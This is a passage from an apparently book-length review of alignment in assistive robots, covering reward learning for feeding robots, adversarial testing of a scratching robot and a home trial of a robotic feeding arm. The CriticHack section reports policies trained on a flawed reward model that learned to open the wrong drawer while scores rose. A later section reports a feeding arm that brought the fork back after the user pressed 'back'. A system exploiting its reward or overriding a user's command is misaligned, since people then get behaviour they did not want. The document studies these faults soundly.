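Later studies have tried several ways to prevent such confusions, though none of the experiments described below involved feeding, dressing or washing anyone. One is to choose the comparisons more carefully. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Since successful agents stop at the goal, a program may wrongly learn that people want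 still water. Their method picks the most informative runs and sorts them into a full ranking. It got better average results than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks, although the statistical evidence was weak. Two established methods of choosing comparisons often did no better than ordinary preference learning.

Those methods all select from existing runs, so they don't help if none of the runs goes behind the head. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new runs. It keeps a range of rewards that fit the user's choices so far, works out the best robot movement under each, and shows the user the pair of movements whose comparison should be most informative. It also rearranges the simulated scene to make the differences easier to see. If the candidate rewards were −d and −|d|, a program like this would soon produce one clip of a spoon going past the mouth and another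 of a spoon stopping at it.

Twenty-five people tried CRED, answering six comparisons per task. In one task, a robot carried coffee across a table and was supposed to avoid the electronics. CRED's learned reward had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended one, compared with 0.75 for a method that used random scenes and 0.51 for another standard method. The gap between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but CRED did significantly better than both methods in a navigation task. The researchers told participants what to prefer so that they could measure accuracy, but this meant the study did not test how hard it is for people to work out what they want.

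*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the user change the scene while the robot repeats the same movement. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also change its posture and path length, and they might have cared about any of these changes. If they move the laptop instead, only the laptop can explain the correction. In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could identify which object mattered from arm movements, but one could from scene edits. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have yet to run a user study. For feeding, a user could leave the spoon where it was and slide a virtual head forward until the spoon was behind it.

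### Asking for reasons

A person who picks a clip could also say why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained simulated arms to handle the larger of two cubes. In one task, the arm had to pick up the larger cube, which was always red during training. When the colours were swapped, the accuracy of an ordinary image-based reward fell from 83% to 17% because it had learned to favour red.

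The method attaches a short reason to a comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It converts the reason and the robot's behaviour into lists of numbers, then splits the reward into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the choice. Accuracy with swapped colours rose to 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four. In a version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still raised accuracy from 54% to 78%, which would matter to a user who finds speaking tiring. But a program supplied all the choices and reasons, and real explanations would be messier.

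Stated reasons would probably help less with the spoon. If every clip shows a frontal approach, the spoon gets closer to the mouth as it moves further back, so a program could still take "the spoon is closer to the mouth" to mean that the spoon is further back.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), which learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, has a similar limit. It uses a language model to mark which measurements are relevant to an instruction, and penalizes the learned reward for reacting to the others. Two experts guided a real arm through 1,200 demonstrations of handing over a mug. The movements its reward selected fell short of the best available ones by 45% less than those of an earlier method, or 59% less when the researchers marked the relevant measurements correctly themselves. But the spoon's position relative to the mouth would be relevant to any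 sensible instruction about feeding, so the method would not penalize −d.

A learned reward can also work for the objects in the demonstrations but fail for new ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, when the people wanted to keep liquids away from electronics. The system uses a language model to infer the purpose behind the demonstrations, then matches new objects to familiar ones based on that purpose. This worked better than matching by appearance or name in four simulated tasks with more than fifty new objects.

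### Checking a reward before a robot trains on it

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this kind of error reaches physical robots. The study tested Robometer, a model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. After training on Robometer's scores, the arm opened the correct drawer in 10.2 percentage points more of its trials, but it also opened the wrong one instead in 10.9 points more. On a real arm, the share of trials that ended with only the wrong drawer open rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after this training, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

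Training appeared to be going well, judging by the success rate. Robometer also did well on the usual test, ranking a success above a failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure stayed high because most other failures involved little progress and got low scores.

Luo and colleagues worked out that, at least under light training, a type of behaviour becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the behaviour it can replace. Here successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so training increased both successes and wrong drawers. To check a reward before training, someone can collect a few hundred runs of the starting policy and label those that show the worrying behaviour. If the labelled runs score above average, the reward needs fixing before training begins. The check was right in all nine of their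 studies, though they made two of the predictions after training.

A feeding team could use the same check on runs in which the spoon passes the mouth, but only if the starting policy produces such runs. If the spoon never goes behind the head, there is nothing to label, which is how the spoon error went unnoticed.

Someone could stage the failures instead. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failed attempts for improving Robometer: a person guiding the arm through the failure, the robot's own mistakes, videos of people failing at the task by hand, and simulation. Average success on three real tasks was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73% with the improved ones. The failures that were easier to collect helped nearly as much as the harder ones. Adding more data did not always help. Twenty of the robot's own runs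 per task left the reward worse than no extra training, though the longer training that came with them may be the cause.

Scores on held-back runs were still a poor guide to which reward would work best on the robot. Across 15 cases, two such scores had correlations of 0.40 and 0.24 with actual success, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The scores did reveal one plainly broken reward. For a feeding robot, useful examples of failure might be easy to collect, since a researcher could film a hand moving a spoon past a mannequin's head.

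## A scratching robot tested against ordinary human movement

The spoon in the last experiment went behind the head because the recorded runs did not include examples of what to do there. A robot that has practised with one simulated person can have similar gaps in its training, because a real user may move in ways the simulated one never did.

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search, run in simulation, for natural-looking human movements that make an assistive robot fail. The robot scratches an itch on a person's arm, and it succeeded nearly every time with the simulated partner it had trained with. The search found movements that made it fail, sometimes by hitting the person's head.

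### Two players and one reward

The person knows where the itch is and the robot does not. He and colleagues treat this as a game for two players who want the same thing, a model that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) set out. At every step both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is the part of the reward that only the human knows. In the scratching task, θ is the position of the itch.

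Because the reward is shared, the human gains by making θ easy to work out and the robot gains by working it out, so neither teaching nor learning has to be programmed as a separate goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game and found that the simulated human did begin to teach. They present the game as a formal version of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to identify and act on its user's objectives.

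The scratching robot cannot ask questions, so it has to guess where the itch is from how the person's arm moves, for example when somebody turns a forearm to expose a spot. He et al. made this easier by allowing only two itch locations, halfway along the forearm and halfway along the upper arm. The robot did not have to find out how hard the person likes to be scratched, or whether they want to be scratched at all.

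### Training with a simulated partner

He and colleagues first trained a simulated person and a robot together, each learning from the shared reward. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Clegg, Erickson and colleagues, 2019) had used this method to train robots to dress people in hospital gowns and T-shirts. He and colleagues then stopped training the simulated person and trained a new robot to assist it, using the first robot as a model to copy. A run lasted 100 time steps and counted as a success if the robot made meaningful contact with the itch for 25 of them.

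They also had to fix the reward, because the original from Assistive Gym did not fully account for unwanted behaviour such as swinging the robot's arm about or bumping into the person. They increased the penalty for keeping the tool far from the person and added a penalty for touching anything but the person's arms.

A robot and a simulated person that train together can settle on habits that work for nobody else. If the simulated person always lifts an elbow when the upper arm itches, the robot may learn to go to the upper arm whenever an elbow rises. It will then misread a real person who lifts an elbow to get comfortable, even if it succeeds almost every time with its training partner. Erickson and colleagues had already seen a scratching robot's success rate fall from 48% with simulated people to 0% with real people in virtual reality. It reached 62% after they retrained the robot with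 more realistic bodies.

### Searching for movements that make the robot fail

The search uses another simulated person, an adversary, which learns to move so as to maximize

−R − λD

Here R is the robot's reward, D is the distance between the adversary's movements and normal ones, and λ (lambda) is a number the researchers choose. The term −R rewards the adversary for making the robot perform worse, and −λD penalizes the adversary for moving abnormally.

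Suppose the adversary has only three ways to move, with these invented values:

| Movement | R | D | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 5 | Score if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reach | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Arm held out further than usual | 20 | 2 | −20 | −30 | −220 |
| Wild flailing | 0 | 10 | 0 | −50 | −1,000 |

When λ is zero, the adversary flails because there is no penalty for strange movement. Almost any robot would fail in that case, so the result is not very informative. When λ is very large, the adversary sticks to the usual reach and the robot does well. The useful values lie in between, where the adversary produces a movement that looks fairly normal but still ruins the robot's performance.

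To measure D, He and colleagues recorded 40 runs of the original simulated person, about ten minutes in total. They trained a neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish these runs from the adversary's, while training the adversary to make the two harder to distinguish. An adversary's naturalness is roughly how often the discriminator classifies its movements as the original person's. An adversary's "adversarialness" is how badly the robot performs with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

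Each value of λ produces one adversary, plotted as a point on a graph with naturalness on the horizontal axis and adversarialness on the vertical. The curve through the outermost points is the frontier. For each adversary on it, the search found no other that was both more natural and more harmful. The area under the curve is the robot's score, and a smaller area means a more robust robot. If the robot fails only when people flail, the curve drops steeply as naturalness increases and the area is small. If it also fails with near-normal movement, the curve stays high and the area is large. He and colleagues warn that a robot can score well even when one movement is dangerous, so they recommend looking at the whole curve.

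A small change in λ can shift the adversary from flailing to near-normal movement, so evenly spaced values may miss the behavior in between. RIGID, the method developed by He and colleagues, tries a spread of values, then adds more where naturalness jumps most. Each frontier took 54 training runs and 648 processor-core hours. The standard robots often failed with adversaries whose naturalness was between 0.4 and 0.8.

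### People in virtual reality

He and colleagues then checked whether real people could find worse failures than RIGID had. Eight novices wore headsets, watched a few successful runs and let the virtual robot scratch them. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, tried to make the robot collide with the body. The two robots tested had been trained the same way from different random starting points. Everyone's results fell under the frontiers, so RIGID had found movements at least as harmful as theirs at any given level of naturalness.

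According to the expert, one robot was easier to make fail, and extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable rotation. This robot also had the larger area under its frontier, so the score matched the expert's judgment of which was less robust. This is a single anecdote about two robots, but the failure is concerning because people stretch, point and reach for cups throughout the day, and a user might do so while being scratched.

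He and colleagues call the frontier "exhaustive" if it encloses every failure that a person could produce. Tests with eight people who had just watched successful runs, and with one determined colleague, could not establish that. An experiment in the paper's appendix is evidence against it: when the researchers measured D with a different statistic, the search found some failures that the original version had missed. RIGID is a good way to find failures, but it does not guarantee that none remain.

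The researchers also tested whether the naturalness score matches human judgement. Fifteen novices compared RIGID's movements with those of the virtual-reality users at similar naturalness scores, judging which were closer to the original simulated person's, and saw no large difference. In two smaller studies with five novices each, runs with higher adversarialness looked more dangerous and runs with higher naturalness looked closer to the original. But the fifteen novices saw still images of single moments, so they compared postures more than movements. They also used a simulated person as the reference, so they did not have to judge whether real people move that way.

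### Four ways of training the robot

If RIGID can find failures, it can also compare training methods. He and colleagues computed a frontier for standard training and for three alternatives.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with one simulated person | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Training with three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
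| PALM, which learns to predict the person's movements | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Standard training, then retraining on failures RIGID found | 0.473 | 1.0 |

The method with three simulated people adapts work by Czempin and Gleave and is meant to keep the robot from depending on one person's habits. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced PALM, which condenses the person's recent movements into a few numbers and learns to predict the next movement from them. The robot uses those numbers as a description of the person and adjusts its help accordingly.

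The 2023 paper reports that existing robust methods improve on standard training by this measure. In its table, however, PALM's area is 0.668, which is worse than the 0.630 for standard training, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The difference may not mean much, because the frontiers vary from one search to the next, the table has no error ranges, and PALM's deficit of 0.038 is about the same size as the 0.046 gain from training with three people. On these numbers, neither established method clearly made the robot more robust.

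Both also made the robot worse at its ordinary job. The robot trained with three people failed about one time in six. A user who moves much like the original simulated person would be better off with the standard robot, while a less predictable user might accept some missed scratches in return for fewer collisions, so the area alone isn't enough to decide which robot someone should have.

Retraining on the failures had a larger effect and did not reduce success. He and colleagues selected the most harmful adversaries with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them as partners in 15% of further training. This looks promising, although the retrained robot also had more training than the standard one, and the same kind of search produced the adversaries for both training and testing. The result would be more convincing if new users in virtual reality also struggled to make the retrained robot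 fail.

### Misalignment or poor generalization

The feeding robot earned a high reward while taking the spoon behind the head, but the scratching robot earns a low reward when it fails, because the adversary searches for those cases. The scratching robot's objective already favours scratching the itch and penalizes hitting people, so with perfect sensing and control it would do the right thing. Spinning when an arm stretches out is therefore a capability failure. Machine-learning researchers would call it poor generalization, since the policy works in familiar situations but breaks down in unfamiliar ones.

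The fault lies mainly in the robot's practice rather than its objective. The engineers wanted a robot that could cope with other people, and their reward would have measured success with them too. But the robot trained on only one simulated person, whom it learned to scratch almost perfectly. One objection is that the engineers therefore set too narrow an objective, which the robot achieved. This has some merit, because choosing whom a robot practises with is a decision about whom it will serve.

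A robot that misreads the person's arm and scratches the wrong spot is pursuing the wrong aim. The person would experience a calm, competent robot that ignores what they want. The shared-reward model is useful because it represents this mistake in θ, separately from clumsiness. The area under the frontier does not distinguish the two, since both lower the reward.

RIGID also cannot detect a fault in the reward itself. If a robot scratches the right place in a way that the person hates, and the reward does not reflect this, then R stays high and the adversary is not steered toward such cases. The original reward's failure to penalize the arm-swinging was a fault of this kind, and the researchers had to notice it themselves.

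### Natural for someone with a tremor

In this study, "natural" means hard to distinguish from 40 runs of a simulated person who had trained with the robot. A person with a tremor or spasticity (involuntary muscle tightening) may never move like that, so the discriminator would probably rate their everyday movements as unnatural. Failures with them would then appear at the end of the graph where even a good robot is expected to fail, so a robot could have a small area while failing such a user every day.

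*Robot-Induced Bias in Movement Smoothness Metrics for Rehabilitation* (2026) simulates healthy reaching as one smooth movement, and reaching after a stroke as a series of overlapping movements that get smaller, with random errors of direction in all but the last. A robot that guessed where the itch was from the start of such a reach could easily go to the wrong place.

It is hard to filter out unwanted movement without losing some intended movement. *A Transparent 3-DoF Assistive Device for Upper-Limb Tremor and Ataxia Compensation* (2026) cites a review of tremor-suppressing devices in which the best performer also removed 17% of the user's voluntary movement. A scratching robot that filtered out shaking might likewise discard part of the signal it uses to locate the itch.

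The discriminator also has a weakness with tremors and spasms, which are largely matters of timing, because it has no memory and judges each moment separately. He and colleagues note that their search therefore mostly finds dangerous positions and may miss subtler timing problems.

Older simulators model impairments in simple ways. In Assistive Gym, Erickson and colleagues model a tremor by shifting the joints by a fixed angle of up to 20 degrees, reversing direction at every time step. They model weakness by cutting each joint's strength to as little as a quarter. The PALM study imitates impairment by penalizing the simulated person for moving, so that it makes less effort. This may suit somebody with weak arms, but a person with spasms moves when they don't want to. Such details probably matter, since Clegg and colleagues found that training a dressing robot for a specific impairment greatly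 improved its performance in simulation.

RIGID does not require the reference movements to come from a typical body. He and colleagues point out that they could come from real people, so a team could record a particular user and search for failures around that person's own way of moving. Ten minutes of recordings might give the method enough data but miss a spasm that happens twice a day.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

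Recent studies have used more realistic people, though mostly without disabled participants. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to He and colleagues' task, tested a real robot that scratched the forearms of twelve people aged 18 to 35. The robot had trained entirely in simulation, with simulated people who kept still. It touched 79% of the markers when participants held their arms still, and 63% when they moved the arm once partway through.

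In simulation the robot had scored 92% both with and without movement, so the simulated test did not reveal that movement would be a problem. The simulator counted a marker if the tool passed within two centimetres, and this looser standard explains part of the gap between simulated and real results, but not why movement hurt performance only with real people. The simulated arms shifted by two or three centimetres, whereas participants chose how far to move.

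In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated person to train robots that help people stand up. They also used a discriminator to keep the simulated person's movements natural, but trained it on motion recordings of six real people. To represent weakness, they reduced joint strength to a quarter. In simulated trials across four levels of strength, a robot that practised with both strong and weak versions succeeded 95.7% of the time. The success rate was 90.3% for a robot that practised only with the strong version and 94.0% for one that practised only with the weak version.

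The weak version still learned its style of movement from the same six people, but real weakness often changes how people stand up as well as how hard they can push. Moving to a physical robot was also difficult. In tests on a mannequin, the robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough, and the researchers had to add five real demonstrations before trying it with one able-bodied volunteer.

*GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts how far a person can reach from scores that occupational therapists already record, which would spare users a session in a motion-capture laboratory. Eleven volunteers aged 20 to 30 wore resistance bands that imitated three patterns of impairment, and a therapist scored them. The predictions were better than those of a model that treated everyone alike, but they did not distinguish between people with the same imitated condition, which is a serious limit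 for a method meant to personalize care. Resistance bands also restrict an arm without making it shake or jerk.

*Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) also deals with restricted joints. Its robot adjusts the position and angle at which it meets the person's hand to suit a stiff elbow, shoulder or wrist. The tests of this adaptation used simulated arms.

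In *Physical Twins*, Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models of an average user fail people with muscular dystrophy or spinal muscular atrophy, whose posture and movement differ greatly from the average and whose joints may move inconsistently. They built a mechanical shoulder with motors that resist when a robot pushes the arm past a programmed limit. A robot can make mistakes on the shoulder without hurting anyone, and researchers can change the software to match a different person's limits. They still have to measure those limits on real people, and the limits don't describe how an arm moves on its own.

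## A feeding robot from the laboratory to one man's home

Unlike most of the volunteers who tried the scratching robots, many people who need a feeding robot cannot pull an arm away if something goes wrong. The University of Washington says its Personal Robotics Lab has worked on a feeding arm for such people for about a decade. The work began at Carnegie Mellon University, where the arm first succeeded in feeding somebody a marshmallow. It later fed people fruit salad and then whole meals. In September 2024 it spent a week in the home of Jonathan Ko, a Seattle patent attorney who is paralysed from the neck down.

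The arm is a commercial product, the Kinova Jaco, which has six joints and fits on a power wheelchair. Its buyers have to steer every movement themselves. *People with motor impairments help develop robotic feeding assistant* (Sadiq, 2025) is a radio interview with Ko and the engineer Amal Nanavati, who led the home trial. Nanavati said that people who had tried to eat by steering the arm needed five to 45 minutes for a single bite. The Washington group added a camera at the wrist, a force sensor in the fork and software that can pick up food and deliver it. They then had to decide how many decisions to leave to the software.

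### Who chooses the angle of the fork

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues invited ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, to eat pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe in the laboratory. The participant always chose the fruit. The three remaining decisions were whether the fork should go into the fruit straight or tilted, whether it should reach the mouth level or tilted, and when it should approach.

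With full autonomy, the robot made all three decisions and treated an open mouth as the signal to approach. With low autonomy, the person made all three by choosing options on a screen, although the robot still planned and carried out the movements. In each of the three versions with partial autonomy, the robot made one decision and the person made the other two.

Participants tried each partial version twice, once working properly and once with a deliberate error. In the timing error, for example, the robot waited five seconds too long after the participant opened their mouth. The robot always recovered after one try. After each trial, participants rated their control over the meal, the effort involved and their willingness to use such a robot every day.

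The differences in ratings between levels of autonomy were not statistically significant. Participants tended to find low autonomy more work than full autonomy, but partial autonomy did not seem to save them effort, and they slightly preferred low autonomy for daily use. This makes sense, because with partial autonomy the user still has to watch the screen to answer two questions, and the decision handed over to the robot can go wrong. No participant noticed the five-second delay. On average, participants said they would tolerate failures in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth.

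Participants differed in how much control they wanted. One wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another, a 40-year-old man, wanted the robot to act autonomously until something failed, then ask him how to proceed.

The evidence that more autonomy is not always better is therefore thin. The design also favoured low autonomy, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that the person's choices would always work and only the robot's own choices could fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. Eight more people watched the trials on video and also tended to prefer low autonomy to partial autonomy with errors, but again the differences were not significant. The clearer result was among the participants themselves, where the six with the most limited movement gave significantly higher ratings on the autonomy questions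 than the other four. This suggests that people who can do more for themselves expect more of a robot.

### Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko

The participants in that study judged a robot that others had designed. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users* (2024) reports that only about half of user studies of physically assistive robots include any members of the group the robot is meant for. For the next version of the arm, the research team worked with two community researchers, who helped design the system, interpret the results and write the paper. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*.

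The first was Tyler Schrenk, who had quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury and had run a nonprofit for assistive technology. The group met him in 2018. For a long time he had let only his mother feed him, and went without food rather than let anyone else do it. He thought he could adapt to a robot because "it would be me feeding me".

Schrenk's most important suggestion was to control the arm from a web page. Several users had told the group that they already had a joystick or switch by their face and did not want another device there. Schrenk knew that people usually learn to use these devices to operate a phone, tablet or laptop. A page that opens in any browser would therefore work with whatever equipment the person already had.

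He also tried three mock-ups of the screen for choosing a bite. In the first, the user taps a point on a live picture of the plate. The second shows a button for every piece of food the software detects, which soon clutters the screen. The third has buttons with the names of foods, which is less work, but there is little the user can do if the software keeps mistaking the food. They settled on tapping the picture, with food names as a later option for people who want less control. After the user taps, the software outlines three candidate pieces around that point, and the user picks one.

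Schrenk died in 2023, months before the first multi-day trial was due to start in his home. His friend Ko took over the role to honour his work. Ko cannot sit up for several days in a row and spends every other day in bed, so he needed an arm that could stand on a bedside table as well as one on a wheelchair. In the radio interview that Sadiq presents, Ko said that many people who cannot feed themselves may not be getting into wheelchairs at all.

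### Fifteen things that go wrong with a bite

Before building the system, the group and Schrenk listed the ways a bite can depart from the plan. Engineers call these events off-nominal.

| The person | The robot | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| No longer wants the bite | Hits an object | Food falls off the fork |
| Gets drawn into a conversation | Fails to see the food | Person, robot and plate are in unexpected positions |
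| Cannot eat, for instance because of a cough | Fails to pick up the food | The local network fails |
| Takes only part of the bite | Fails to see the face | The phone or laptop running the web page fails |
| Presses the wrong button | Stops too far from the face | Voice control fails, for instance because of noise |

Most of the entries in the robot's column are capability failures, but the first entry in the table is different. If someone stops wanting a piece of broccoli while the robot is bringing it, a robot that delivers it perfectly is doing what the person wanted ten seconds ago, and no improvement to its camera will reveal the change of mind.

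Schrenk observed that users could deal with many of these events themselves if they could repeat a movement, steer the arm or adapt it to their surroundings. Nanavati and colleagues built the system around this idea. In earlier research systems, the robot's own program moved from one step of the meal to the next. The group's 2020 robot let people stop it but not restart it. In the new system, the web page starts each step, so the user can pause the arm, send it back or choose something else at any point.

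### How the arm stops

The emergency stop is an ordinary accessibility switch, plugged into the laptop that runs the robot and placed wherever the user can reach it. Ko had a switch on either side of his head.

A separate program, the watchdog, runs a set of safety checks 60 times a second. It confirms, for example, that the force sensor and the stop switch are still connected and that nobody has pressed the switch. If every check passes, it sends an "all clear" message. The arm stops if half a second passes without one, so a crashed program or a loose cable stops the arm just as pressing the switch does.

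The arm also stops when the fork meets too much force. The limit depends on the task:

| What the arm is doing | Force threshold |
|---|---|
| Approaching the face | 1 N |
| Picking up food | 50 N |
| Anything else | 4 N |

One newton, about the weight of a small apple, is too little force to push a fork into a raw carrot, so the threshold for picking up food has to be much higher. Reaching that threshold during this step can mean that the fork has gone far enough, and the robot then lifts the food.

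A force threshold works only after the fork has touched something, which may be too late to prevent an eye injury. The robot's planning software therefore keeps general arm movements behind an imaginary wall about 30 centimetres in front of the face. Only the final approach crosses the wall, in a straight line so that the person can see where the fork is heading.

### From watching to steering

The system has variable autonomy, which lets the user take over control in stages. While the arm is moving, the user supervises it and can pause it, then choose to continue, try again or go back. If none of these helps, the user can switch to teleoperation, with on-screen buttons that slide the fork, rotate it or turn one joint at a time. For example, a user might let the robot find the food, pause it just above the plate and steer the last few centimetres.

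The user can also give the robot more autonomy. By default, it waits for a button press before it approaches the mouth and again before it leaves, but a setting called auto-continue lets it proceed based on camera images. After the robot picks up food, for example, the software compares the fork with a stored shape of the empty fork and estimates the probability that the fork is holding food. If the estimate stays at 75% or more for three seconds, the arm continues towards the face. If it stays at 25% or less, the arm returns to the plate. For anything in between, the robot waits for the user. This is close to what the 40-year-old man had asked for in 2020.

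The community researchers also helped decide what the screen should show. It displays the time elapsed while the robot is working out a path, and how much of the movement is complete while the arm is moving. A lock icon means that the arm will stay still until the user presses something. Without these cues, a person with a fork near their face cannot tell whether the robot is waiting or about to move.

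### Six meals on campus

The group first tried the system with five new participants and Ko, each of whom ate one meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. Researchers cut up the food and set up the robot. The version they tested left out teleoperation and nearly all the settings.

| Person | How they worked the web page | Median time per bite | Food picked up | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
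|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Voice | 2:26 | 79% | 8 | 1 | D |
| P2 | Stylus | 1:10 | 65% | 2 | 10 | C |
| P3 | Stylus | 1:00 | 69% | 7 | 7 | F |
| P4 | Touch | 1:10 | 88% | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | Touch | 1:15 | 79% | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | Mouth joystick | 1:41 | 78% | 3 | 2 | A |

The times are in minutes and seconds. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite, and four of the five participants named speed as the first thing to improve. C is the average grade on the usability scale.

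Nanavati and colleagues compared the pick-up rates with a target of 80%. They based this target on the 2020 participants' answers about tolerable errors, but the original paper's average of 30% failures implies a target of 70%. The 80% figure uses a geometric mean, presumably of the error rates, since a geometric mean of success rates could not be higher than the ordinary average. The choice of target makes little difference here, because P2 and P3 fell short of both and everyone else exceeded 80% or came within two percentage points of it.

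Users varied a lot in how many problems they could solve themselves. P1 solved eight of nine and P2 solved two of twelve (the paper's text appears to swap their percentages). Over all six meals, users solved 47 problems and researchers stepped in 24 times. But P4 accounts for 22 of the 47, and most of those involved closing browser windows that had popped up over the controls. Without P4, users solved 25 problems and researchers stepped in 21 times. Schrenk was right that users can overcome many problems, but the researchers who stepped in had built the robot, and they will not be in the room when somebody eats with it alone. Teleoperation might have prevented some of those interventions, though it would not have restarted crashed software.

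The number of problems did not reliably predict how people felt about the robot. P4 had the most problems but gave the best grade. P3, who gave an F, already feeds himself with a 3D-printed fork holder and thought the robot would be more useful to people who cannot feed themselves. The research group also repaired and sped up the system between meals, so P4 and P5 used a better robot than P1. Everyone rated the robot at least as highly as they rated their caregivers for independence and for choosing the next bite. Ko and four of the five participants were confident they would stay safe.

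### When somebody pressed the button

During P3's meal, the arm began a very large movement on its way to the plate. A researcher pressed the emergency stop, but the press did not register, so a second researcher shut down the software. The group later replaced the switch's worn adapter. The watchdog checks that the switch is connected and that nobody has pressed it, but it presumably cannot distinguish a press that never reaches the laptop from no press.

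Ko ate next, before that repair. When the arm made another huge movement, he pressed the emergency stop switch and the arm stopped immediately. P5 later pressed the switch by accident. Both times, researchers had to restart the software before the meal could continue, so the emergency stop is poorly suited to short pauses.

To prevent these swings, the group made the software reject any path on which the joints would turn more than a set amount in total. At one point in P4's meal, the only path the software could find in the time allowed involved a big swing, so the arm stayed where it was until a researcher raised the limit. Stopping is better than swinging suddenly, but someone then has to get the arm moving again. The same rule later left the robot unable to reach some of Ko's food.

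The force threshold left the robot stuck in a similar way. After missing a piece of P3's food, the fork stayed pressed against the plate. The force was already over the limit, so every new command failed, including the ones that would have lifted the fork. A researcher raised the arm by hand. The group then programmed the robot to move up one centimetre when a movement fails while it is picking up food.

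A clear alignment failure occurred during P1's meal. He had auto-continue switched on for the approach to his mouth, and he pressed "back" while the fork was in front of his face. The arm withdrew to its staging position, where the camera detected a face at the expected distance, and the arm promptly brought the fork back. The camera and arm worked correctly, but the software followed a standing instruction to approach whenever it detected a face, even though P1 had just told the arm to move away. He had pressed "back" by mistake, but someone who was coughing might have pressed it on purpose. The group fixed the problem before the next meal.

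### Ten meals in five days

At home, Ko had the full system, including teleoperation and all the settings. He used it for breakfast and dinner on the three days he spent in his wheelchair, and for a snack and dinner on the two days he spent in bed. The menu included pizza, chicken teriyaki, avocado toast and charcuterie. He had a strong reason to want such a robot, because when he first moved to Washington, he said in the radio interview, he did not have full-time care and sometimes did not know whether a meal was coming.

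Ko finished all ten meals. In six, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth without him steering it, and in five, it picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from being dependent at meals to needing only supervision, meaning that a caregiver stays nearby and helps now and then. This judgement covers only the eating; researchers still set up the arm, cut the food and watched the software at every meal.

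The robot had more difficulty in the house than it had on campus. Ko's joystick, laptop and stop switch left so little space around his head that he described the arm's route as "threading a needle". He began each meal by adjusting the arm's positions, then tested the movements to see what had changed. His bed's tilt varied from day to day. Sitting in bed also limited his head movement and made some bites tricky, according to the *Student Minigrant Story* (2025) from CREATE, the university centre that helped to fund the trial.

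Lighting was a worse problem. The robot has to find a face before it can find a mouth, and the windows, lamps and white surfaces interfered with face detection. Reflections on Ko's forehead made the software detect faces that were not there, so a caregiver put a cap on him. He also owned a mug with a face printed on it, and he told the host of the radio interview that the robot had nearly tried to feed it.

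In some rooms neither the settings nor a cap helped enough, and Ko feared for his eyes if the robot approached him by itself, so he steered it. At first this took many separate commands, which tired him. Then he found that he could set the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would swing the fork to his mouth. After that, each approach took only one button press. The engineers had provided the setting for other reasons and had not thought of this use.

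Ko also took over when the robot could not pick something up. The journey had damaged a screw hole in the camera's housing, and even a slight tilt of the camera could put the fork five millimetres off-centre, enough to make a piece of food roll away. Sometimes he moved the arm to a better starting point and let the robot try again, and sometimes he controlled the whole pickup himself. He said he would have become frustrated with a robot that kept repeating a failed attempt. He found eating this way "weirdly empowering", even though it took him about three times as long.

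Ko wanted to decide where the fork waited and how it reached him, but not how the computer modelled his bed. He called the settings "the sweet spot". When the researchers suggested that he might describe the surrounding furniture to the planning software, he said, "Totally automate that." A single scale from less to more autonomy would not capture these preferences.

### What Ko could not change

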